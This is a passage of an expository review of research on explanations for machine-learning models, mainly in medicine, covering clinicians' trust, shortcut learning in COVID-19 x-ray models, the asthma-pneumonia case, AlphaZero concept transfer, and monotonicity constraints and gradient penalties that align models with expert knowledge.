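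Nobody in this experiment saw the AI's label without an explanation or simply reread the article, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the explanation. The publisher's leaning is also a rough standard for judging a single short extract. Two trained annotators matched it 90% and 82% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without a better standard, they can't say whether people relied on the AI too much.

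They did not measure how well each explanation fitted its reader's beliefs either, but the comments give some idea. In 119 of the 372 responses, participants gave reasons similar to the AI's, and one wrote that its points were "exactly how I assessed it". Such agreement could make someone more confident. But if the AI and the reader make the same mistake for the same reason, their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

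### Clinicians at work

Experiments with clinicians have found similar gaps. Some of the doctors in the x-ray experiment said they wanted to know how confident a model was in its prediction. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested the effect of giving clinicians this information in an online experiment on breast cancer decisions with 28 healthcare professionals. High confidence scores substantially raised trust, but participants then relied on the system too much and their diagnoses became less accurate. When the scores were low, participants trusted and agreed with the system less and took longer to decide.

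Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a working system called AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which measurements contributed most to it, along with a recommendation written by a language model. Each clinician worked with and without it. With AICare, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain or loss in accuracy.

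The interviews and usage records show that the clinicians compared the AI's list of important measurements with their own understanding of the patient. Senior clinicians examined the underlying data more actively and tried to find faults in the AI's logic, while junior ones used the system mainly to organise their analysis. When the AI's reasoning differed from a clinician's intuition, the clinician did not necessarily trust it less. If the system gave plausible evidence for its conclusion, the clinician often took the disagreement as a reason to think again.

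An explanation can contradict a clinician's view of a patient and still use evidence the clinician accepts, such as a steady rise in a blood measurement. In the x-ray experiment, however, the incoherent explanations only highlighted an irrelevant region, so the doctors had no evidence that could have changed their minds.

*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026), a philosophical paper on medical AI, objects to evaluations that treat trust as equivalent to satisfaction or perceived plausibility. It argues that patients also have to trust their doctors' use of AI, so the doctor's own impression is not all that matters. A doctor's greater confidence does not help the patient unless the diagnosis also improves.

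Higher trust can accompany a worse understanding of the system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people predict the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of a text. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how often people predicted it correctly. Making the program behave more randomly worsened people's predictions, but didn't make it feel less predictable. Trust was negatively associated with correct predictions.

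## What a conflict with prior knowledge can mean

Clinicians often took it as a reason to think again when AICare's reasoning differed from their own. What they should reconsider depends on the cause of the disagreement. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) traces misleading explanations to a fault in either the model or the explanation. An explanation can also contradict an expert because the model has learned a real pattern that would be dangerous to act on, or because the expert is wrong.

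### Four causes and their tests

Suppose a doctor believes that a factor raises a patient's risk, but according to an explanation, the factor lowers it. Each possible cause of this conflict has its own test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation misdescribes the model | Change the factor and run the model again | The output doesn't change as the explanation implies |
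| The model learned something false | Look for the same pattern in data from elsewhere | The pattern disappears or reverses |
| The model learned a pattern that is true of the data but unsafe to act on | Find out whether people's decisions affected the outcomes in the data | The pattern depends on treatment that the model's advice would change |
| The expert is wrong | Check the expert's belief against outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion | The belief doesn't hold |

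Anyone who can run the model can check whether an explanation describes it, without knowing any medicine, so it makes sense to start there. Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure called infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced. It compares the change in score that an attribution predicts with the change that actually occurs:

$$infidelity = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

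Here $\phi$ is the list of weights in the explanation, $I$ is a change to the inputs, $s$ is the model's score, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ averages over many such changes. Our refused loan applicant scores −0.5 with high savings and would score 1.0 without them, a difference of −1.5. The attribution "savings −1.5" matches this difference, so its error for this change is 0. An attribution of "savings +1.5" would be off by 3, giving a squared error of 9.

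*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a similar test for explanations that language models write about their own answers. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should make these predictions more accurate.

Passing either test leaves the other three causes open.

### How likely each cause is

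We can estimate how likely each possible cause of a conflict is before running any test. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a factor raises risk, but according to the explanation, it lowers risk. Suppose also that the model has the correct direction 90% of the time, and the explanation reports the model's direction correctly 80% of the time. If the three kinds of mistake are independent, we can multiply the probabilities for each way the conflict could have happened, then divide each product by their total, 0.284.

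| What went wrong | Probability beforehand | Share of conflicts | Share if the explanation is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the explanation | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.171 | 60% | 6% |
| Only the model | 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.076 | 27% | 64% |
| Only the expert | 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.036 | 13% | 30% |
| All three | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001 | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

An expert who blames the explanation is usually right if the method is the less reliable one, but wrong 94% of the time if it is the more reliable one. The better the explanation method, the more we can learn from a conflict about the model and the world. The expert's confidence that the factor raises risk should fall from 95% to 87% with the less reliable method and to 70% with the more reliable one.

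Even a perfect explanation method can't show whether the model or the expert is wrong. In both columns, the model is about twice as likely as the expert to be at fault, because its error rate is 10% and the expert's is 5%. If the model were right about the direction 99% of the time and the explanation were 99% reliable, the expert would be at fault in 72% of conflicts.

The assumption that the model is independent of prior knowledge also matters. A model that learns from doctors' diagnoses can pick up their mistakes, and its explanations then won't conflict with what the doctors believe.

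### Letters on an x-ray

In 2020, several groups reported AI systems that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest x-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar models to find out what such systems relied on. They assembled their data in the usual way, taking 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images from a single American hospital's collection of over 112,000 images. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict which images were positive.

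Saliency maps of these models sometimes highlighted the lungs. But they also frequently highlighted the markers that label the body's left or right side, and sometimes arrows or the edges of the image. Radiologists don't diagnose COVID-19 from any of these, so either the maps or the models had to be wrong.

DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative x-ray. The models' predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received a marker typical of positive images and fell for the other. Any cut-and-paste might have disturbed the models, so the researchers also swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. The models were using the markers, as the maps had indicated.

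Before making these maps, the researchers had tested the models on x-rays from a region of Spain, where they lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models did no better. The Spanish patients might have tested positive without visible signs on their x-rays, so the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap in performance remained. The best remaining explanation was that the models had learned patterns in the image collections that did not hold elsewhere.

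DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model at another hospital may not be enough to catch every shortcut. Their models also used the patient's position in the image, and the positive and negative images differed in similar ways in the Spanish data. A model can therefore keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital without using signs of the disease. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

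Researchers can also test the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If such a classifier can distinguish positive images from negative ones, the shortcut is present. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset put together by computer scientists, but not in three datasets put together by medical professionals.

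A clean result applies only to the shortcuts people tested for. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' positive Spanish images. Models they trained on these and on negative images from another Spanish collection again did well on similar images and badly on images from other sources. The problem isn't limited to COVID-19, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

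### Asthma and pneumonia

A pattern can hold in every hospital's records and still be dangerous to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, which comes from a mid-1990s project. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients.

Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) But a separate system that learned readable rules had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors believe the opposite, since asthma already affects breathing.

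The accepted reason is that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The rule was true of the records, but only because doctors believed that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and treated these patients accordingly.

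Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die if sent home, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, deaths per 1,000 asthmatic patients rise from 50 to 200.

Testing the model on more records wouldn't reveal this, because the asthmatic patients in those records also received intensive care. A safer model that gave asthmatic patients a 20% risk would look less accurate. The warning sign is that the outcomes already depended on the decision the model is supposed to inform. Sending a random half of asthmatic patients home would test the rule directly, but it would be unethical.

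Whether the model is wrong depends on what it is used for. In another talk, Caruana (2022) says the unedited pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone wants to know what will happen without that care. In our calculation, the same model has the "true direction" for the insurer and the false one for the doctor.

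Direct admission to intensive care, the accepted reason, may not be the full explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied critically ill patients with severe sepsis. After adjustment for other differences, those with stable asthma had about a 35% lower risk of dying within 28 days than those without asthma. Direct admission can't easily explain this difference, because all the patients were already critically ill. But patients having an acute asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care. A single yes-or-no entry for asthma doesn't distinguish stable asthma from an acute attack.

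*Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* also found fewer hospital deaths among women who had asthma as well as COPD, a chronic lung disease. Possible reasons include milder illness on arrival and bias in which patients appear in the hospital records. Sepsis and COPD patients differ from the patients in the original project, so neither study refutes the accepted reason, but both suggest that other factors could have contributed. Sending asthmatic patients home would still be unsafe, since all these studies looked at people in hospital.

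The project's researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural network, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They chose logistic regression instead, because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on one of the project's datasets, of 14,199 patients. This model adds up a separate risk score for each factor and for some pairs of factors, so a doctor can plot each score as a graph. The graphs are the model itself, so the explanation can't misdescribe it. The asthma pattern appeared again, and a doctor could remove it by setting that score to zero or redrawing the graph.

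### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In both medical examples, the doctors were right about the disease. Experts' mistakes are easier to find in chess, because computers play it much better than people and the result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the system for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

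They represented each idea, or "concept", as a list of weights $v$ on the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for a position. To find one, they compared the moves AlphaZero planned to play with a worse line it had considered:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \;\text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's numbers after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line. The concept has to score at least as high in the better line at every step, and minimising the size of $v$ keeps it simple. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

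Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. The researchers kept only those that an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games accounted for them too well.

In the experiment, each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

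| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since the usual formula gives at least about 0.3 for these results. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

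There was also no comparison group that studied other puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned the concepts or only learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, because they look for non-obvious ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

One position shows how a sound belief can mislead an expert. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the standard values in chess books, White gives up nine points for six, so the trade looks bad. According to Schut and colleagues, the trade leaves White better off,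 but it would leave White losing if Black's pawn hadn't moved.

The rule against giving up a queen is still good advice in most games. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players develop biases about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero applies its ideas more flexibly. So an expert who is wrong in a conflict with an AI's explanation may hold a belief that is right in general but doesn't apply to that case.

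The study is only indirect evidence about explanations. The grandmasters saw moves without written reasons, and they missed AlphaZero's ideas rather than rejecting them. Some of their comments show a clash with intuition, such as calling one pawn advance "not natural". But they knew the moves came from a program stronger than any human, and doctors rarely have such a good reason to defer to a model.

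### Does incoherence count against an explanation?

People who reject an explanation as unfaithful because an expert finds it absurd rely on three premises:

1. The expert is right about the factor.
2. The model learned the truth about the factor.
3. The explanation correctly reports what the model learned.

If all three premises were true, the explanation would agree with the expert. When it doesn't, at least one premise must be false, and we can attribute the conflict to the explanation only if the first two premises are better supported than the third.

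The second premise is false in the x-ray example, where the model relied on side markers and had learned something false about COVID-19. The first is false in the example of AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. In both cases, someone who blamed the explanation would have rejected a faithful one.

The asthma model is harder to classify. It violates the second premise if the question is what would happen to patients at home. But if the question is how many die after normal hospital care, the model is right and the doctor's belief is false. The argument therefore also assumes that the expert's belief and the model's prediction are about the same question.

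The third premise is false for saliency maps that barely change when researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers. If such a map highlights the wrong part of an x-ray, the explanation is at least partly at fault.

The argument is partly right. Incoherence does count against both explanations, but it justifies rejecting only the less reliable one. In our calculation, the expert and the model agree 86% of the time, so a conflict multiplies the odds that an explanation is wrong by 0.86/0.14, or about 6. The chance of being wrong rises from 20% to 61% for the 80% reliable explanation, and from 1% to 6% for the 99% reliable one.

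How a conflict with an expert's prior knowledge affects the likelihood that an explanation is faithful depends on how often the expert and the model agree. If the model relies so heavily on shortcuts that it agrees with the expert less than half the time, a conflict makes the explanation *more* likely to be faithful, and agreement can make it less likely.

### Explaining away a real warning

Suppose a hospital blames the explanation software whenever an explanation conflicts with what its experts believe. If the explanations are 80% reliable, the hospital will be right in about 60 of every 100 conflicts, but it will miss about 27 faults in the model and 13 mistakes by its experts. Staff could test an explanation by changing one input and running the model again. This takes very little time, so skipping it is hard to defend when patients could be harmed.

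People can also miss a warning by choosing which explanations to look at. Some of the COVID-19 saliency maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. A developer who showed doctors only those maps and dismissed the ones that highlighted letters as glitches would have made a bad model look trustworthy.

Finding a reason for a strange pattern can make it seem harmless. The claim that asthma lowers risk sounds absurd until we learn that asthmatic patients do better because they get intensive care. That reason makes the pattern more coherent, but it doesn't change the model, which would still recommend sending those patients home. A doctor who hears the reason should ask whether following the model's advice would remove the care that produced the pattern.

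Reasons for a surprising pattern are easy to find. In the later pneumonia model, risk jumps at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have affected patients' activity or insurance. Risk falls again above 100, which they attribute to chance patterns in the records of very few patients, though they also mention that people who live that long may be unusually robust. In his 2022 slides, Caruana proposes a fix that stops predicted risk from falling at that age. The fix is probably sensible, but if people who live past 100 really are unusually robust, it replaces a true pattern with a more believable one.

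Caruana and colleagues found that their model gave the same risk to every heart rate between 40 and 120, which is odd because 120 is well above normal. They went back to the data and found that it contained no heart rates in this range. Hospital staff had apparently considered them all normal, and the dataset recorded them as 0, along with any that nobody had measured. Looking for a medical explanation would not have revealed this.

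The later model assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s project. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. The rule-based system hadn't, so doctors had no strange rule to object to. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and they planned to investigate before changing the model.

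## Building models whose true explanations experts accept

Caruana and colleagues' later pneumonia model let doctors remove a strange pattern after training by redrawing a graph. Developers can also keep such patterns out of a model from the start. An explanation can then describe the model accurately and still fit what an expert believes, because the model itself behaves as the expert expects. (Herman's penalty moved only the explanation towards the reader's beliefs and left the model as it was.)

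### Rules that call confused patients healthy

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, tried to build models for early dementia screening whose explanations doctors would accept. In two common screening tests, patients answer questions, such as what the date is, and repeat a name and address that they have to recall a few minutes later. Doctors add up the scores and compare the total with a threshold. Several machine-learning methods classified patients more accurately than the threshold, and none was much better than the others. The researchers therefore preferred rules, which are easy for a doctor to follow.

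A program called FOCL learned the following list from 300 patient records. A doctor goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies:

1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, "does not know the date" and does not know the name of a nearby street, the patient is normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to recite the address correctly and is over 86, the patient is normal.
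3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, the patient is normal.
4. Otherwise, the patient is impaired.

If a 70-year-old with eight years of education answers every question correctly, none of the first three rules applies, so the list classifies the patient as impaired. If the same patient forgot the date and the name of the street, the first rule would apply and the result would be "normal". This explanation is perfectly faithful, since the rules are the model, but it makes little sense to a neurologist.

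The odd tests come from the way FOCL builds a rule. To describe the normal patients, it first picks the test that best separates them from the impaired ones. It keeps only the patients who pass, picks the best test for that smaller group, and continues until no impaired patients remain. It then sets aside the normal patients the rule covers and starts a new rule for the rest.

The last tests in a rule therefore depend on very few patients, and a useless test can look good by chance. Suppose three normal and three impaired patients are left, and FOCL can choose from 30 useless tests that each patient has an even chance of passing. There is a 38% chance that at least one of these tests separates the two groups perfectly in the wrong direction. With ten patients in each group, the chance is about 0.003%. A misdiagnosis or a patient's lucky guess at the day of the week also matters more in a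 small group.

The other cause is near-ties between tests. In a small group, "does not know the street" and "made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address" might identify the normal patients equally well. FOCL has to choose one, and the data don't show that a doctor would find the first absurd.

Shortening the rules helps, but not enough. When FOCL only ordered its rules by accuracy, its lists contained an average of 18.63 tests, of which 12.13 went against medical expectations. A procedure that kept only the most useful rules, and sometimes only the first part of a rule, reduced the average to 4.65 tests, of which 2.13 went against expectations.

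### Filtering the tests

A monotonicity constraint allows an increase in one input to push a model's output in only one direction. Pazzani and colleagues added such constraints to FOCL with a small change to its search:

1. The user states the direction of each factor. For example, more mistakes in recalling the address can only make impairment more likely, and so can greater age. More education can only make it less likely.
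2. FOCL lists the possible next tests for a rule about normal patients, such as "fewer than 2 mistakes", "more than 2 mistakes", "knows the date" and "does not know the date".
3. It deletes every test that contradicts a stated direction, here "more than 2 mistakes" and "does not know the date".
4. It picks the best remaining test in the usual way, then repeats steps 2 and 3 for the patients who pass.

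For rules about impaired patients, the filter deletes the opposite tests. With the filter on, a better answer can never change someone's result from normal to impaired. The conditions for being normal only require good answers, so a better answer can't break them, and it can't newly meet a condition for being impaired.

The researchers randomly split the data 50 times into 210 patients for training and 105 for testing, and compared the two versions of FOCL on each split. They also showed two neurologists 16 lists from each version in random order. Each neurologist rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list in screening.

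| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Tests per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Tests against medical expectations | 2.13 | 0 |
| Willingness, neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Willingness, neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The second had no connection with it and didn't know its aims, but the constraints raised both neurologists' ratings by just over two points. Willingness was also more strongly correlated with the number of violations than with the number of tests in a list. The strength of the correlation with violations was 0.43 for the first neurologist and 0.62 for the second, compared with 0.21 and 0.02 for tests.

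Even so, the second neurologist remained unwilling to use most of the lists. The third rule in one of the constrained lists may explain why. It classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, including a retired professor who can't recall the address or say the months backward. Monotonicity constraints only prevent individual tests from pointing in an unacceptable direction, so the list as a whole can still give a result that a neurologist would reject.

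The same three researchers repeated the comparison in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), using data on dementia and the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

### Nine constraints on a cancer model

Rule lists with four or five tests are very small by current standards. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. They used the records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment.

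Five clinicians filled in a survey about how an increase in each factor should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. The researchers looked for factors on which most of them agreed, and settled the final list with their main clinical collaborator. The list had nine factors for which an increase should only lower the chance of survival: age, other illnesses, the level of PSA (a blood marker), four measures of how far the cancer has spread, and two grades for the appearance of the cancer cells.

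To see what a model had learned about a factor such as tumour stage, the researchers gave every patient in the test data the same stage and averaged the predicted survival, then repeated this for each of the other stages. The average should never rise as the factor increases. In a model trained without constraints on data from 68,345 patients, it rose in places for tumour stage, PSA and one of the grades. Some of these rises occurred at values that many patients had, so a shortage of data can't fully explain them.

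Imposing the nine constraints removed the rises, and the AUC was 0.77 with and without the constraints. Vallon and colleagues also trained both versions on hundreds of random samples of different sizes. The constrained model did better when trained on only 100 or 200 patients, and the two performed about equally well when trained on more.

As the samples grew, the gap between the two models on individual patients narrowed but levelled off above zero, whether measured by predicted survival, patient ranking or feature attributions. A patient may therefore get a noticeably different prediction depending on which model the hospital picks, and the hospital can't use the AUC to choose between them.

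### Could clinicians tell the models apart?

Vallon and colleagues then asked six clinicians to compare the two models' explanations for 36 patients each, making 216 comparisons in total. For each patient, the clinicians saw two bar charts, one per model, showing the five most important factors and how far each raised or lowered predicted survival. They chose the chart that showed the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed.

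The more the two explanations differed, the more often clinicians chose the constrained model (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues see this as first evidence that clinicians can recognise which model better fits their experience, so developers might one day train such models on clinicians' preferences.

Overall, however, clinicians showed no preference for the constrained model. They chose it in 47.7% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), a result reported in an appendix. They were also no more confident when they chose it.

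The two results are hard to reconcile. Each extra unit of distance between the explanations multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by about 1.34. If we ignore differences between the pairs of models, this implies that clinicians chose it about 33% of the time at a distance of 3 and 61% at a distance of 7. The first figure suggests that they preferred the *unconstrained* model when the explanations were similar, which nobody predicted. It should be near 50% if they had just found similar explanations hard to tell apart. There were only 216 comparisons, so much of the pattern may be chance.

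The bar charts may also have hidden the important difference between the models. A chart for a man with a PSA of 8 could show that this level lowers his predicted survival, which looks sensible under either model. Clinicians would see the fault only by comparing him with an otherwise identical man with a PSA of 9 for whom the model predicted better survival. The two neurologists read whole rules and could see a backward test, while these clinicians saw one patient at a time. They also compared models trained on 400 patients each, not the pair with an AUC of 0.77.

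So the study gives good evidence that constraints can make a model's behaviour fit clinical expectations without reducing its accuracy, but very little evidence that clinicians then find the model's explanations more acceptable.

### Why coherence can cost nothing

A constraint reduces the set of models that a training procedure can choose from. If $F$ is the full set and $C$ the part of it that obeys the constraints, then

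$$\min_{f \in C} loss(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in F} loss(f)$$

A constraint cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data. It leaves that fit unchanged if at least one of the best models satisfies it, which is more likely when there are many good models. Pazzani and colleagues mention a search for every decision tree that perfectly fitted a set of 20 examples. It found more than 25,000, and on average, about 20 of the trees for each set had five tests or fewer.

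Researchers call this situation underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure don't determine which of many equally accurate models will result. Whether a model treats not knowing the date as a sign of health can then depend on accidents such as the choice of training examples, unless a constraint based on the expert's knowledge settles it.

A constraint can even improve accuracy on new patients, because it excludes some models that fit the training data by luck. This probably explains why the constrained cancer model did better with 100 or 200 patients.

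Constraints that contradict experts' beliefs can make a model less accurate. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed all of their constraints, so that greater age made dementia less likely, accuracy fell to 88.1%. When Vallon and colleagues reversed their nine constraints, the model did significantly worse at every sample size. The experts' beliefs evidently contained real information about the patients.

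But reversing every belief in the dementia study lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. The reversed version was still more accurate than a standard decision-tree program without constraints, which scored 86.7%. If nine beliefs out of ten are right, the false one may reduce accuracy too little for anyone to notice. A developer could test the beliefs by removing the constraints one at a time, though even then a small effect could be indistinguishable from noise.

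### What a constraint can hide

Suppose low and high levels of a substance in the blood are both dangerous, but doctors know only about the danger of high levels. Among patients with low, medium and high levels, 8%, 4% and 6% die. If the groups are equally large and the model's predicted risk cannot fall as the level rises, its best fit by squared error is 6% for all three. The level would then appear to make no difference, which would hide both the danger of low levels and the danger doctors already knew about.

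Pazzani and colleagues wrote that they would tolerate violations if accurate results required them, and that a violation might lead to new insights. But their program deleted every forbidden test, however strong the evidence for it. They planned a softer version that would prefer tests without violations but allow a forbidden test if no permitted one was informative enough. When two tests were about equally informative, this version would still pick the one that makes sense to a doctor, but it would let a strong exception through for someone to investigate.

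A hard constraint makes more sense when people already know why a pattern is unsafe, as with asthma and pneumonia. It would stop the model from lowering patients' predicted risk because they have asthma, but it couldn't show how high their risk would be without intensive care.

The invented lender from earlier could also use a constraint. Suppose it learned its formula from past loans and now retrains it so that savings can't count against anyone. The weight on savings would probably rise from −1.5 to 0. If the other weights stayed the same, the refused applicant would score 1.0 and get the loan. A faithful explanation would no longer include the reason the applicant found ridiculous. But if people with large savings do miss more payments, the lender will lose money on them.

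The old pattern could also return through another input. In the earlier example where everyone with large savings lives in one postcode, the retrained formula could count the postcode against them instead of their savings. It would satisfy the constraint but lead to the same refusals, and the people refused might like the new reason even less.

### Penalising a model for its reasons

Directions don't help with images, because no doctor believes that a brighter pixel in the top left corner should raise the risk of pneumonia. Doctors do know that some regions shouldn't matter at all. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this kind of knowledge into a penalty during training. Their training procedure minimises

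$$L = L_{answers} + \lambda_1 L_{reasons} + \lambda_2 L_{size}$$

with

$$L_{answers} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}$$

$$L_{reasons} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\right)^2$$

$$L_{size} = \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if an expert has marked input $d$ as irrelevant for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called an input gradient, measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if that input changed slightly. It is also a simple feature attribution, so the second term penalises the model whenever its explanation gives weight to an input the expert has marked as irrelevant. The third term keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$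 small.

Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients for inputs that an expert had marked as irrelevant. They did not reward large gradients for relevant inputs, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be. They also made the penalty soft, in case the expert's marks were imprecise.

They tested it on images of handwritten digits. In each training image, they put a small grey square in a random corner, in a shade that depended on the digit. In the test images, the shades were random. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images, because it had learned to use the squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network reaches on digits without squares.

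Developers normally choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by trying several values on data held back from training. The appendix explains that this does not work here because the held-back data contain the same misleading squares, so the model that relied most on the squares would look the most accurate. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal.

### Flat in the wrong places

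The method assumes that a model works correctly if its explanation looks right. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue that input gradients are too fragile to support that assumption, since a tiny change to an image can alter them completely.

A model can have zero penalty and still depend on the grey square. Suppose its output is $3s^2 - 2s^3$, where $s$ is the square's brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The slope is $6s(1-s)$, which is 0 for both black and white. If the training images contain only black and white squares, the penalty is zero and the explanations show no reliance on the square. But changing the square from black to white moves the output from 0 to 1.

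Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere near the training image:

$$\max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \left\lVert\, m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \,\right\rVert$$

Here $m$ marks the irrelevant inputs, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\xi$ is any change smaller than $\epsilon$. In our example, the method would detect the slope of 1.5 at a brightness of one half if $\epsilon$ were large enough. Computing the exact maximum is impractical for large networks. One version of the method tries random changes and keeps the worst, and another searches for the worst change step by step, but both can miss it. A third version, Cert-R4, calculates a limit that the true maximum can't exceed.

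The table shows average accuracy followed by accuracy on the worst group of cases, which falls when a model relies on a shortcut that fails for that group.

| Training method | Digits with grey squares | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 64% / 22% | 82% / 52% | 71% / 53% |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 92% / 85% | 73% / 63% | 75% / 65% |
| Cert-R4 | 97% / 95% | 85% / 72% | 83% / 82% |

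In photographs of skin lesions, a model can learn to use bandages. The 2017 penalty raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by 9. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalised model had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the irrelevant regions. They blame the third term of the loss function, which the 2017 penalty needs to work well but which weakens the model's response to everything. Cert-R4 improved both figures, so the drop in average accuracy came from the 2017 method rather than from ignoring the bandages.

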